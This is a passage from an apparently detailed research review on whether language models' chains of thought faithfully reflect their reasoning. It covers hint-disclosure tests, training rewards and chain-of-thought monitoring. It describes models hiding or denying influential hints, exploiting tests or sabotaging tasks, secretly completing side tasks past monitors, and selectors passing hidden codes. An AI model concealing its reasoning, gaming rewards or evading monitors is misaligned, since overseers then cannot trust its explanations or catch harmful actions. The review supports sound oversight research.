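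High scores may instead result from how replies are scored. On film reviews, where the only answers are "positive" and "negative", o4-mini gave its original answer in just 1.6% of trials when given a single sentence of its chain, although it could still read the review. Random guessing would match the original answer about 50% of the time. Many of its replies probably contained no answer that the scoring program could find, and if such replies count as changed answers, they also inflate necessity. An earlier correction to the program reduced Claude Opus's necessity on a news-sorting task from 73% to 3.5%. Giving each model its own chain back intact would show how often the answer changes even when the chain does not, but Basu and Chakraborty describe no such control.

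### Planting a hint

Editing a chain of thought can't reveal what it leaves out. To find an omission, a tester needs to know a cause of the answer in advance, and the easiest way is to plant one. Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this method for language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), adding cues to their prompts that favoured a particular answer. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the cues shifted the models' answers, but the chains contained no reference to them.

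The tester runs each question twice, once plain and once with a hint that points to a target answer $t$, usually a wrong one. Only questions where the answer moves to the target count as influenced:

$$I = \{\, j : \hat{y}_{\text{plain}}^{(j)} \neq t^{(j)} \ \text{and}\ \hat{y}_{\text{hint}}^{(j)} = t^{(j)} \,\}, \qquad \text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{chains in } I \text{ that credit the hint}}{|I|}.$$

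Suppose the hint changes the answer to its target on 60 of 200 questions, and 15 of those 60 chains of thought mention the hint as a reason. The disclosure rate is $15/60 = 25\%$. The other 140 questions are excluded because they give no sign that the hint influenced the answer. With only 60 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 37%.

Some answers also change by chance from one run to the next. If a second run without the hint would have changed 10 answers to the same targets, then about 10 of the 60 changes were unrelated to the hint, and it was accurate for those chains to omit it. Excluding those changes would bring the rate closer to $15/50 = 30\%$.

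In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length. They used six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion and an answer key hidden in the question's formatting. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25% of the cases where it influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that disclosed it, so brevity wasn't the reason. Some models denied there was a hint, writing "I don't see any hints in this question".

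Young repeated the experiment on 12 openly available reasoning models and collected 10,276 answers influenced by hints. Disclosure ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation. Models disclosed some kinds of hint far more often than others. They disclosed 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers, who found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

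These newer, higher figures don't prove that models have become more open. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its earlier 39%. Young used more explicit hints and a broader standard for disclosure, and the model may also have changed between the studies.

Deciding what counts as crediting a hint is a serious problem. On the same answers, one language model acting as judge found 69.7% disclosure, while a keyword search backed by a panel of three other models found 82.6%. For hints that quoted a professor, the figures were 53.9% and 97.3%. A chain that says "the professor believes the answer is B, but let me check" matches the keywords without admitting any influence. The panel also read only the first 4,000 characters of each chain, although one model's chains had a median length of 3,818 tokens, several times as much text.

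Users often see only the reply that follows the chain. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final replies. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains and in none of its replies. Young describes this as systematic suppression, but the replies could equally omit the hint because they are short and leave out most of what the chain contains. In either case, a user who reads only such a reply does not see the hint mentioned.

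### Influence without disclosure, and the reverse

Lewis-Lim and colleagues used both kinds of test on the same answers and found cases where a chain passes one and fails the other. One case involved R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. On commonsense questions where a hint changed the model's answer, the probability of the hinted answer started low and rose as the chain went on. The chain evidently helped to produce the answer, but it never cited the hint as a reason. The other case involved QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, on graduate-level science questions. The hinted answer was already highly probable before the chain began and stayed so throughout. The chain correctly cited the hint as the cause, but the chain itself seems to have had little effect on the answer.

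Zaman and Srivastava look for cases of the first kind by taking chains that failed the hint test and replacing each with three dots. If the hinted answer then changes,

$$\hat{y}(x_{\text{hint}}, \text{“...”}) \neq \hat{y}(x_{\text{hint}}, c),$$

they count the chain as faithful on this measure. It would be more precise to say that the answer depended on the chain. The hospital's paragraph about clots could pass as well, even if the D-dimer request had prompted it.

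### Does fine-tuning on reasoning change the scores?

Distillation is the common training method closest to what the hospital did. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared three distilled models with three instruction-tuned models (trained to follow instructions and suit people's preferences) and two models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. On questions about common sense, law-school logic and graduate science, the distilled models changed their initial answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the reinforcement-trained models.

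Two other studies appear to show that reinforcement learning causes the difference. In their sentence-deletion study, Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning was the strongest predictor of faithfulness in their sample. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) ran two separate tests, replacing the model's reasoning with random reasoning in one and adding a wrong suggestion to the question ("I think the answer is ...") in the other. They count a model's behaviour on a dataset as ideal if the random reasoning lowers accuracy significantly and the wrong suggestion doesn't. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B behaved ideally on 83% of datasets, and three distilled models did so on 50%.

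Most of the disagreement disappears when the results are sorted by how each model was trained and what each test measured:

| Measurement | Instruction-tuned | Distilled | Reinforcement-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis-Lim and colleagues: answer changed after the chain | 25% | 65% | 24% |
| Basu and Chakraborty: deleting a sentence changed the answer (mathematics) | unclear | 91% and 93% | 11%, 28% and 88% |
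| Fu and colleagues: datasets where random reasoning lowered accuracy | 53% | 94% | 92% |
| Fu and colleagues: the same, and a wrong suggestion did not | 30% | 50% | 83% |

The two "DeepSeek-R1" models in the sentence-deletion study are distilled models, versions of Qwen and Llama fine-tuned on R1's text. They belong in the middle column, where their results match those of Lewis-Lim and colleagues. The claim about reinforcement learning therefore rests mainly on o4-mini, whose scores are suspicious. Basu and Chakraborty class two of the low scorers, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.5, as general-purpose, but Young lists both as trained with reinforcement learning. Basu and Chakraborty also treat the reasoning version of Grok-4 as not trained with reinforcement learning because of how it behaved in their test. This makes the argument partly circular, because the training was supposed to explain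 the behaviour.

The study by Fu and colleagues conflicts less than its headline suggests. Random reasoning lowered the distilled models' accuracy on 17 of 18 datasets and the reinforcement-trained models' accuracy on 11 of 12. The distilled models fell short of the ideal because wrong suggestions also affected them, though often only slightly. For the 32-billion-parameter distilled model, this effect averaged 2.5% of the largest possible drop, and on multiplication an effect of 2.3% was enough to disqualify it from the "ideal" label.

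Reinforcement-trained models can therefore score low in one study and high in the other. They often have the right answer before they write the chain, so the chain seldom changes it, but random reasoning can still mislead them, as it misled the models Cox and colleagues studied. The two studies also used different questions. Lewis-Lim and colleagues chose mostly questions on which chains were known to help little, whereas Fu and colleagues used arithmetic, mathematics and formal logic.

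The studies also edited different text. DeepSeek-R1 writes a long thinking section and then a shorter set of steps with its answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues treated the thinking section as the chain, while Fu and colleagues randomised each part separately. Randomising only the thinking made no significant difference on any of Fu and colleagues' datasets, but randomising only the steps cut accuracy on nine-digit addition from 99.6% to 27.8%.

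Fine-tuning on reasoning text seems to make models rely more on writing out their reasoning. The distilled medical model described earlier changed in the same direction, becoming less likely to give its eventual answer before the chain. But the comparison between finished models is loose, because they differ in many ways besides the kind of fine-tuning. Lewis-Lim and colleagues note that distilled models start out less certain, and their 65% is not far below the 75% expected from random first guesses on four-option questions. They may depend on the chain largely because they have lost, or never acquired, the ability to answer without it. The test with random reasoning also shows no difference between Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a well-matched pair from the same base model. Random reasoning lowered the accuracy of both on all six datasets.

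Fine-tuning on answers alone can have the opposite effect. In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) fine-tuned models on exam and reading questions with answers but no reasoning. Afterwards, cutting the chain short changed Llama-3-8B's answers less often, but the rate hardly changed for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One of the fine-tuned Llama's chains repeats nearly the same sentence about a serious condition over many steps. An answer is unlikely to depend on such repetition, so Llama's drop may reflect damaged chains as much as a new way of reaching answers.

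None of this shows that fine-tuning on reasoning makes models disclose more in their chains of thought. All of Young's models had some reinforcement learning, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of distillation. His claim that training method matters more than size is also hard to test with 12 models that differ in many ways. Two models from the research institute AI2 scored 56.9% and 81.0%, even though both were trained with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Young cites an experiment by Feng and colleagues in which three reasoning models disclosed hints much more often than models without reasoning training, but the experiment used only one kind of hint. He also reports that in the study by Chen, Benton and colleagues, disclosure rose modestly and then levelled off under reinforcement learning that rewarded final answers rather than disclosure itself. When such training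 taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

### Different tests, different verdicts

Developers have no agreed test for whether a particular chain of thought is faithful. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label over 1,000 chains from four models as faithful or unfaithful, then compared eleven detection methods with the labels. Their main score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of unfaithful chains a method finds with the share of the chains it flags that are unfaithful. On GPT-4o-mini's algebra chains, cutting the chain short scored 10.7, while random labelling scored 10.1. On Qwen2.5's algebra chains, deleting steps scored 22.7, random labelling 40.7 and adding mistakes 59.2. Language models that read and judged the chain usually came closest to the experts.

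That ranking is weaker evidence about faithfulness than it seems, because the experts labelled chains by reading them for signs such as skipped steps and selective explanations, without access to the models' internal workings. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, such labels can't establish faithfulness, and another reader would be expected to agree with them better than an experiment does. A low score for the cutting test shows that it disagrees with readers, but not which of the two is wrong.

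Other papers define faithfulness differently. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a chain is faithful if another model judges that it contains the relevant information and is consistent with its answer, so a coherent rationalisation would pass. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) requires the information that determines the answer to travel from the question through the chain to the answer, which is closer to causal dependence. Depending on the definition, a developer could therefore report a high faithfulness score for a model that ignores its chains, or for one whose chains conceal a hint.

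### What an incomplete chain is good for

Many safety researchers want to read chains for a more limited purpose, to catch a model that is about to do something harmful. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a chain can be useful for this without being a complete account. Models that exploited flaws in their tests or sabotaged a task have often written explicitly that they were doing so, with phrases such as "Let's hack". An automated monitor that reads the chain can then flag the action, even if the chain omits much of what led to it.

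Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a chain may contain such evidence. On a hard enough task, a model must write down intermediate results, as the iGSM models apparently did on long problems. On easier tasks it may still write out its reasoning from habit, but this is less dependable because training or awareness of being watched could change the habit. They point out that existing faithfulness tests don't separate these two cases and mostly use simple questions. A model whose chain leaves out its use of a professor's hint on a multiple-choice question may still need to write out its plan for a long and difficult task.

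They acknowledge limits to their argument. Some harmful acts need little reasoning, and a harmless-looking chain is not strong evidence of safety. Models are also getting better at working without a chain. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that this already casts doubt on the future of monitoring, though it finds that training can make chains more informative. Sometimes a chain adds little to what the model's internal values already reveal. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites work by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who used a model's internal values before the chain began to predict whether it would use a hint. They predicted this as well as a monitor that read the entire chain.

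If the model writes in its chain of thought that a D-dimer request points to an embolism, the hospital has good reason to look for a shortcut. But the hospital learns very little from a chain of thought that omits the request, particularly if the model could have made the diagnosis without writing anything.

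## Training signals that judge the answer, the steps or their faithfulness

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own chains of thought and learns from their scores, so the reward is the supervision. Developers can score the final answer, the individual steps, or how accurately the chain accounts for the answer.

### Four chains for one patient

An outcome reward scores only the final answer. Suppose the hospital continues training its model this way, with 1 point for the right diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. For the woman with the swollen calf, who did have an embolism, the model writes four chains:

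| Chain | Reasoning | Diagnosis | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weighs the calf, the fast pulse and the flight | Embolism | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Misreads the pulse as slow and calls that a sign of a clot | Embolism | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | Weighs the same facts as chain 1, then picks the wrong disease in its last line | Pneumonia | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Invents a fever and a cough | Pneumonia | 0 | −1 |

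A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each chain with the others written for the same question. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, give the advantage of chain $i$ as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Here both are 0.5, so a right answer gets $(1 - 0.5)/0.5 = +1$ and a wrong one gets $-1$. Training makes every token of a chain more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. It therefore reinforces chain 2's mistake about the pulse as strongly as chain 1's sound reasoning, and it discourages the correct observations in chain 3 along with the bad conclusion.

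Over many questions, an outcome reward can still favour sound reasoning indirectly. Suppose half of a model's chains are sound, and sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 60%. The average reward is 0.75, with sound chains averaging 0.15 above it and unsound ones 0.15 below. Training therefore gradually shifts the model towards sound chains. If both kinds are right 90% of the time, which is most likely on questions that need few steps, the reward favours neither.

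Some tasks even reward a shortcut. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* uses arithmetic problems that come with a professor's guess, which is right 75% of the time. A model that copies the guess earns the reward whenever the guess is right, regardless of the arithmetic in its chain of thought.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* shows that a rising reward can reveal little about reasoning. The researchers trained models on eight mathematics problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came close to its maximum reward after 55 updates, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302. By then, Llama had gained 10.8 percentage points on MATH-500 and Qwen 29.7. Llama's reasoning chains also supported its correct answers much less often than Qwen's did, according to a judge model. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the right answers to many training problems with the model's most common wrong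 answers. Llama's reward rose almost as quickly when 90% of the problems had wrong answers as when none did.

### What a reader can learn from a reward rule

A reward rule can be short enough to publish in full. Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical-R1*, do this for a medical model with 3 billion parameters. The score of a response $o$ is

$$r(o) = 10\, r_{\text{accuracy}}(o) + r_{\text{reasoning}}(o) + 0.5\, r_{\text{consistency}}(o).$$

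The accuracy term is 1 if the model chooses the right option. The reasoning term is 1 if the response separates its analysis from its conclusion in the required format, and 1.5 if the conclusion also refers back to the analysis. The consistency term is the share of tokens that count as effective, which discourages the model from producing irrelevant text or switching to another language.

From this, a reader can work out that a right answer in the wrong layout can score 10.5, while a wrong answer that is otherwise perfect scores 2. Correctness therefore outweighs the rest in the raw scores, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group. If all four chains in a group are right and only two refer back to the analysis, their scores are 12, 12, 11.5 and 11.5, and their advantages are again +1, +1, −1 and −1. Once the model answers most questions correctly, a half-point bonus for a cross-reference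 can influence training as strongly as correctness did before.

The rule specifies which responses developers selected for, but not how the trained model produces them. The woman's paragraph would score 12 whether the model relied on her calf or on the phrase "D-dimer requested". A conclusion can also refer back to the analysis without depending on it. Nor does the rule show which chains the model wrote during training, and GRPO can only reinforce those chains.

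Gu and colleagues report that their rule improved faithfulness, which they measure as the number of distinct claims in a response that judge models find accurate and relevant to the case. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, their final model made 9.15 such claims per response and had an accuracy of 58.1%. A model with the same starting point, trained with rewards only for accuracy and a general layout, made 7.66 and had an accuracy of 48.9%. However, a model can raise its count of correct claims just by writing more. The final model also made more unsupported or invented claims per response (0.66) than the original model did before any of this training (0.40), though fewer than the model with the simpler reward (0.81). These counts measure factual correctness and relevance, so a response could do well on both while misdescribing how the model chose its answer.

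### Rewarding the steps

A process reward scores each step of the chain, so it can give chains 1 and 2 different scores. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared supervising the steps with supervising only the final answers. On school mathematics, supervising only final answers produced about as many right answers and needed less labelling. But more of its right answers came with faulty reasoning, unless the training included feedback on steps or a learned reward model that imitated such feedback.

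Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so newer methods use an automatic checker. Gui and colleagues trained models on questions that require combining facts from several documents. They know which documents contain the necessary evidence, and a verifier checks whether each step rests on that evidence. Let $V = 1$ if it does and $V = 0$ if it doesn't. In the version that worked best, they multiply the advantage at each step by

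$$M = \begin{cases} V & \text{if } A_i > 0, \\ 1 - V & \text{if } A_i \le 0. \end{cases}$$

Of the four chains, this method reinforces all of chain 1 but only the steps in chain 2 that the evidence supports, so it doesn't reinforce the mistake about the pulse. In chain 3 it penalises only the final leap to pneumonia. It never directly penalises the mistake in chain 2, because penalties apply only to chains with below-average rewards. If a faulty step nearly always comes with a right answer, this method will rarely discourage it.

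Gui and colleagues also changed the answer reward to teach the model to refuse when the documents are insufficient. If the model initially answers a share $x_0$ of questions correctly and $y_0$ incorrectly, its reward is $+y_0$ for a right answer, 0 for an unnecessary refusal and $-x_0$ for a wrong answer. When a question is answerable, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the model's chance of being right exceeds $x_0/(x_0 + y_0)$. For a model that starts at 68% right and 16% wrong, roughly the figures for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that threshold is 81%. A reader can derive the threshold from the rule, but can't tell from it how, or how well, the trained model estimates its chance of being right.

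During training, the share of Qwen's steps that the evidence supported rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while ordinary GRPO produced no meaningful improvement. A rise was expected, because the method rewards something very close to that share. The result on school mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, is more convincing. There, the share of supported steps in correct answers was 68.3%, compared with 52.3% for GRPO. When Gui and colleagues used the step-level signal without the new answer reward, correct responses fell from 82.8% to 77.8% and wrong answers fell from 14.4% to 12.0%. With both changes, 82.4% of responses were correct and 7.3% were wrong.

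*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes a different method, also called FaithRL. A checker compares each sentence of the chain with the text the model was given. When it finds an unsupported sentence, the training program cuts the chain there and has the model continue from the sentences before it.

In both methods, a step is "faithful" if the source material supports it. Checking for this is useful in a medical chain, and would catch an invented fever. But every step in the woman's original paragraph has support in her history. A process reward would therefore score them all as faithful even if the test request had led the model to the diagnosis, because comparing steps with documents doesn't show what influenced the model.

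### Rewarding chains that predict behaviour

Rewarding an accurate account of the model requires measuring the model itself. Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt at this in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In one version, they had a model write ten chains of thought for each question and scored each chain by how much the probability of the final answer depended on the number of steps the model had seen. They kept the best chain for each question and fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring examples. The scores improved only slightly, and the improvement did not carry over to other sets of questions.

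This has two likely reasons. The score describes a relation between a chain and the model that wrote it, whereas fine-tuning only makes the chain's words more probable. The selected examples may also have been disproportionately hard questions, because a model's answer depends most on its chain when it can't answer directly.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, see the first problem as a general limitation of training. Ordinary objectives score each output separately, so they miss properties that only show up when outputs for related inputs are compared. They propose training with a function $\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)$ that scores two inputs and their outputs together. For the hospital, $x_1$ could be the woman's history with the D-dimer line and $x_2$ the same history without it. The function would give a low score if the diagnosis changed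 and the first paragraph did not mention the request.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, built a method of this kind. As in the tests with planted hints, the model answers each question with and without a cue, such as a professor's opinion. A second model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue, the chain and the answer, and predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. The chain counts as faithful if the prediction is right:

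$$F = \mathbf{1}\big[g(x_o, r_o, y_o, x_c) = y_c\big],$$

where $g$ is the simulator, $x_o$, $r_o$ and $y_o$ are the original question, chain and answer, and $x_c$ and $y_c$ are the changed question and the model's answer to it. A chain fails if it hides a cue that changed the answer, and it can also fail by blaming a cue that made no difference. The model is free to keep following the cue as long as its chain says so.

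When a chain fails, the model gets up to ten attempts to rewrite it to credit the cue openly. Training then makes the successful version more probable and the failed one less probable. These rewrites resemble answer-conditioned rationales because the model already has information about how it behaves without the cue when it writes them. At inference, it has to infer that behavior without running the version of the question that omits the cue.

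On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, gpt-oss-120b's chains of thought before training let the simulator detect 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed the answer. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms in under 3% of the other cases. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a spouse's last doughnut and adds that they think it wasn't. The trained model writes that it would normally judge this unacceptable but will adjust its response to match the user's view. Task accuracy usually changed by no more than one or two points.

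Hase and Potts trained on six cues and tested on six others, and much of the improvement carried over, though not to every kind of influence. For this comparison, they combined the detection rate and the false alarm rate into one score. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on cues against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect.

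They also trained on more general changes, such as asking about a mixture of gases instead of a mixture of minerals, or reversing "most" and "least". The simulator's accuracy rose by about two points on the sentence questions. Its predictions improved on two of the four datasets in the main experiment because the model's answers had become easier to predict even without the chain. Training on one kind of change did not help with the other. The phrase "D-dimer requested" falls between a professor's hint and an ordinary fact about a patient, so it is hard to say whether a model trained this way would mention using it.

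This definition of "faithful" comes closer than the others in these training studies to requiring a correct account of what produced the answer, because a chain can satisfy it only by matching the model's measured behaviour. But it covers only the changes that researchers tested.

### Stopping once the answer is available

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, try to remove reasoning that a model writes after it already has the answer. They took sample chains, stopped the model after each step and asked for an answer. They call the first step that yields the correct answer the commitment point $c$. In a chain of $T$ steps, the share that comes later is

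$$\frac{T - c}{T - 1}.$$

If a six-step chain already yields the right answer after step 2, that share is $4/5$, or 80%. Parekh and Goyal call these later steps "theater". They trained a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations, to recognise these steps. During reinforcement learning, a chain whose average probe score is too high earns no reward and gets an advantage of zero.

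Suppose the probe filters out chain 2 in the hospital example. The rewards become 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Chain 1 now has an advantage of +1.73, and chains 3 and 4 have −0.58 each. Training neither encourages nor discourages chain 2, but it favours chain 1 more strongly than before.

The clearest result came from programming problems, where the probe flagged 26.7% of chains after ordinary training and 7.6% after filtered training. The policy might have learned to avoid being flagged without becoming more faithful, so Parekh and Goyal also used GPT-4.1 as a judge, without access to the probe's scores. GPT-4.1 rated 49% of the ordinary chains and 73% of the filtered ones as faithful. Penalising length instead made the chains shorter but raised the flagged share to 37.4%. The changes were smaller in the other domains. The reported 100% reduction on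 school mathematics is a fall from three chains out of 500 (0.6%) to none.

Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 77.8% to 83.0%. On programming, accuracy peaked higher than the ordinary model's during training, but the final model solved 18.3% of the test problems, compared with 21.4% for the ordinary one. The difference is four problems out of 131, and each condition had only one training run, so it could easily be due to chance.

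Parekh and Goyal say that their measure does not show whether the chain supports the answer or caused it. A model could take a shortcut, give a false reason in one sentence and stop, and its chain would count as faithful. The filter may also remove text that people want. If a medical model can diagnose an embolism after the first sentence of its chain, a later paragraph explaining the diagnosis to the doctor counts as theater.

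### Consistency can fall, and a reward for it can backfire

Outcome rewards can weaken even the simple agreement between a chain of thought and its answer. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer counting and spatial questions about images. The reward was 1 for a right answer in the required format and 0.1 for the format alone. They call a chain "faithful" if its conclusion matches the final answer, as judged by another language model, and they note that this is weaker than the usual meaning in interpretability research.

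During training, accuracy rose and faithfulness generally fell, even on ordinary questions. The model increasingly chose one option after its reasoning had supported another. Adding a mix of helpful and misleading captions and openings to the training examples made the model more robust to false captions, but faithfulness still declined.

Zhao and colleagues then rewarded the model only when the answer was right and the chain agreed with it, which kept the two consistent. When they combined this reward with the altered training examples, however, the model learned to follow the helpful captions and openings, which led easily to a correct answer and a matching chain, rather than to tell good context from bad. Results also varied between random seeds, sometimes by more than they did between training datasets, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain.

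Their tests on finished models show that accuracy and faithfulness can conflict. If someone starts a model's chain of reasoning with a false claim about the image, the model can still answer correctly by ignoring the chain, but then the chain doesn't explain the answer. If the model follows the chain, its answer will be wrong. Among the openly available models, those that best withstood false openings were also the least consistent. A model can be both accurate and faithful only if it notices the error and corrects it in the chain, as closed commercial models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did.

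Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can also affect how consistent a model's reasoning is with its answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* compares copies of Llama-3.2-3B fine-tuned on the same 43,500 mathematics problems. Some learned to write long reasoning followed by the solution, and others learned to write the solution alone. During reinforcement learning, the copies trained on reasoning more often wrote reasoning that supported their answers. They also improved on new problems in settings where the others mostly did not. The effect was strongest in a copy that had first been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

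So readable reasoning in the training data made the model's chains support its answers better, at least for one small model in mathematics. However, the judge saw only the text, so the result doesn't show whether the model relied on its chains. The reasoning examples also contained about four times as many tokens, although the researchers argue that this is negligible next to the 52 billion tokens.

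### When the record of supervision is wrong

All of this assumes that developers know what their reward scored. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a case in which they did not. Anthropic generally avoids training against chains of thought because it wants to use them as evidence about its models. But a technical error gave the reward code access to the chains in about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks were office work, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

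Suppose a model cheats on a task and admits it in the chain, and the reward penalises the admission. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by no longer mentioning it, and the second option makes the chain less informative. Hase and Potts also use a reward that depends on the chain, but theirs rewards the model for disclosing an influence. A reward that favours chains which merely look good gives the model an incentive to hide such influences.

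How much the error mattered depends on what the reward code did with the chains. If it only checked the numbers in a finished spreadsheet, access to the chain would have changed nothing. In some cases, though, the chains went to preference models, which score text by learned preferences and could respond to almost anything in it. Anthropic writes that it does not know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning, but that it may plausibly have had some effect on the model's ability to hide information. In one test, the model secretly completed a side task while writing a long chain 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. The error alone can't easily explain that increase, since Opus 4.6 had been exposed to it too.

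The report also describes a less direct influence on Mythos Preview, which learned early in its training from transcripts of older Claude models. Those models had learned from still older ones, and some of the oldest had been under some pressure to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A complete record of the supervision behind a model's chains of thought would therefore have to include its predecessors' training.

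Before the disclosure, someone who read only the intended rule would have concluded that the reward never depended on the chain, which could have been false for those 8% of episodes. Anthropic's developers could check this directly by changing only the chain in stored episodes and rerunning the reward code to see whether the score changes.

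## Models built so that the explanation determines the answer

A model that writes a chain of thought can usually use the whole patient history when it answers, whatever the chain contains. Some developers prevent this by giving only the explanation to the part of the model that produces the answer, so they don't have to rely on training to make the answer depend on the explanation.

### Selecting words and answering from them

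*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016) introduced a design with two networks. A selector $s$ reads the whole text $x$ and marks each word as kept or dropped. A predictor $p$ receives only the kept words and gives the answer:

$$z = s(x), \qquad \hat{y} = p(x \odot z),$$

where $z$ has a 1 for each kept word and a 0 for each dropped one. Researchers usually call the kept words a rationale, although nobody wrote them as grounds for a label. Training needs no human highlights. It rewards right answers, penalises selections that are long or scattered, and adjusts both networks together.

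For the woman with the swollen calf, the selector might keep "swollen calf", "fast pulse" and "ten-hour flight". The predictor then never receives the line "D-dimer requested", and changing the dropped words cannot change the diagnosis as long as the selection stays the same. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) takes its title from this guarantee. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) concludes that the design ensures the selected words "were responsible for the classification".

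This holds only if the selection stays the same. The selector receives the D-dimer line as input, so that line may affect which words it selects.

### How a selection can carry the answer

Take two patients whose notes differ only in the test request, and a selector that has learned to treat the request as a sign of embolism:

| Note | Selector's own conclusion | Words it passes on | Predictor's answer |
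|---|---|---|---|
| "Swollen calf, fast pulse, D-dimer requested" | Embolism | "Swollen" | Embolism |
| "Swollen calf, fast pulse" | Pneumonia | "Swollen calf" | Pneumonia |

The predictor has learned that one word means embolism and two words mean pneumonia. The test request determines the diagnosis even though the predictor never receives the request, and the doctor sees "swollen" as the reason.

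This example adapts one from *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021), in which a selector keeps the first word of a positive film review and the first two words of a negative one. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) describes an even simpler code, in which the selector keeps a comma for one class and a full stop for the other. Such a model loses no accuracy, because the selector can use the whole text. Keeping the selection short does little to prevent such codes, because there are 161,700 ways to choose 3 words out of 100 and a code for two diagnoses needs only two of them.

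A doctor would notice if the selector passed on only a comma. Zheng and colleagues also describe a version that nobody would notice, in which the selector first decides whether a review is positive or negative and then keeps the three most positive or three most negative words to match. If a patient had a swollen calf and a cough, a similar selector could pass on the swollen calf when the test request suggested embolism and the cough otherwise, and either would look like sensible medical evidence.

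This can happen without anyone intending it, because joint training rewards any code that raises accuracy. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows that joint training can create a link between the selected words and the label that did not exist in the original data. One remedy, from *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, is to train a rival selector that tries to make matching selections from texts of the opposite class. The rival can easily select commas too, so a code based on them no longer helps. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) lists several other remedies, but reports that selections are still poorer with pretrained language models than with older, simpler networks.

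Another option is to train the two networks separately, as one of the baselines in *ERASER* (2019) does. Its selector learns from human highlights, and its predictor learns to answer from those highlights, so the two can't develop a private code. But annotators who know the diagnosis will tend to mark the words that support it, so a selector may be able to imitate them well only by first guessing the diagnosis. Written answer-conditioned rationales have the same problem.

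Zheng and colleagues tested how predictable real selectors are. They trained two models on film reviews and replaced single words with close synonyms, counting only replacements that left the model's answer unchanged. The selection still changed 33.5% of the time in the more accurate model and 22.6% in the other. In the more accurate model, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the one replaced. Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences, and got 45 of 80 right, which is close to chance. These results don't prove that the selectors were signalling, but they do mean that the students couldn't tell why a selector kept the words it did.

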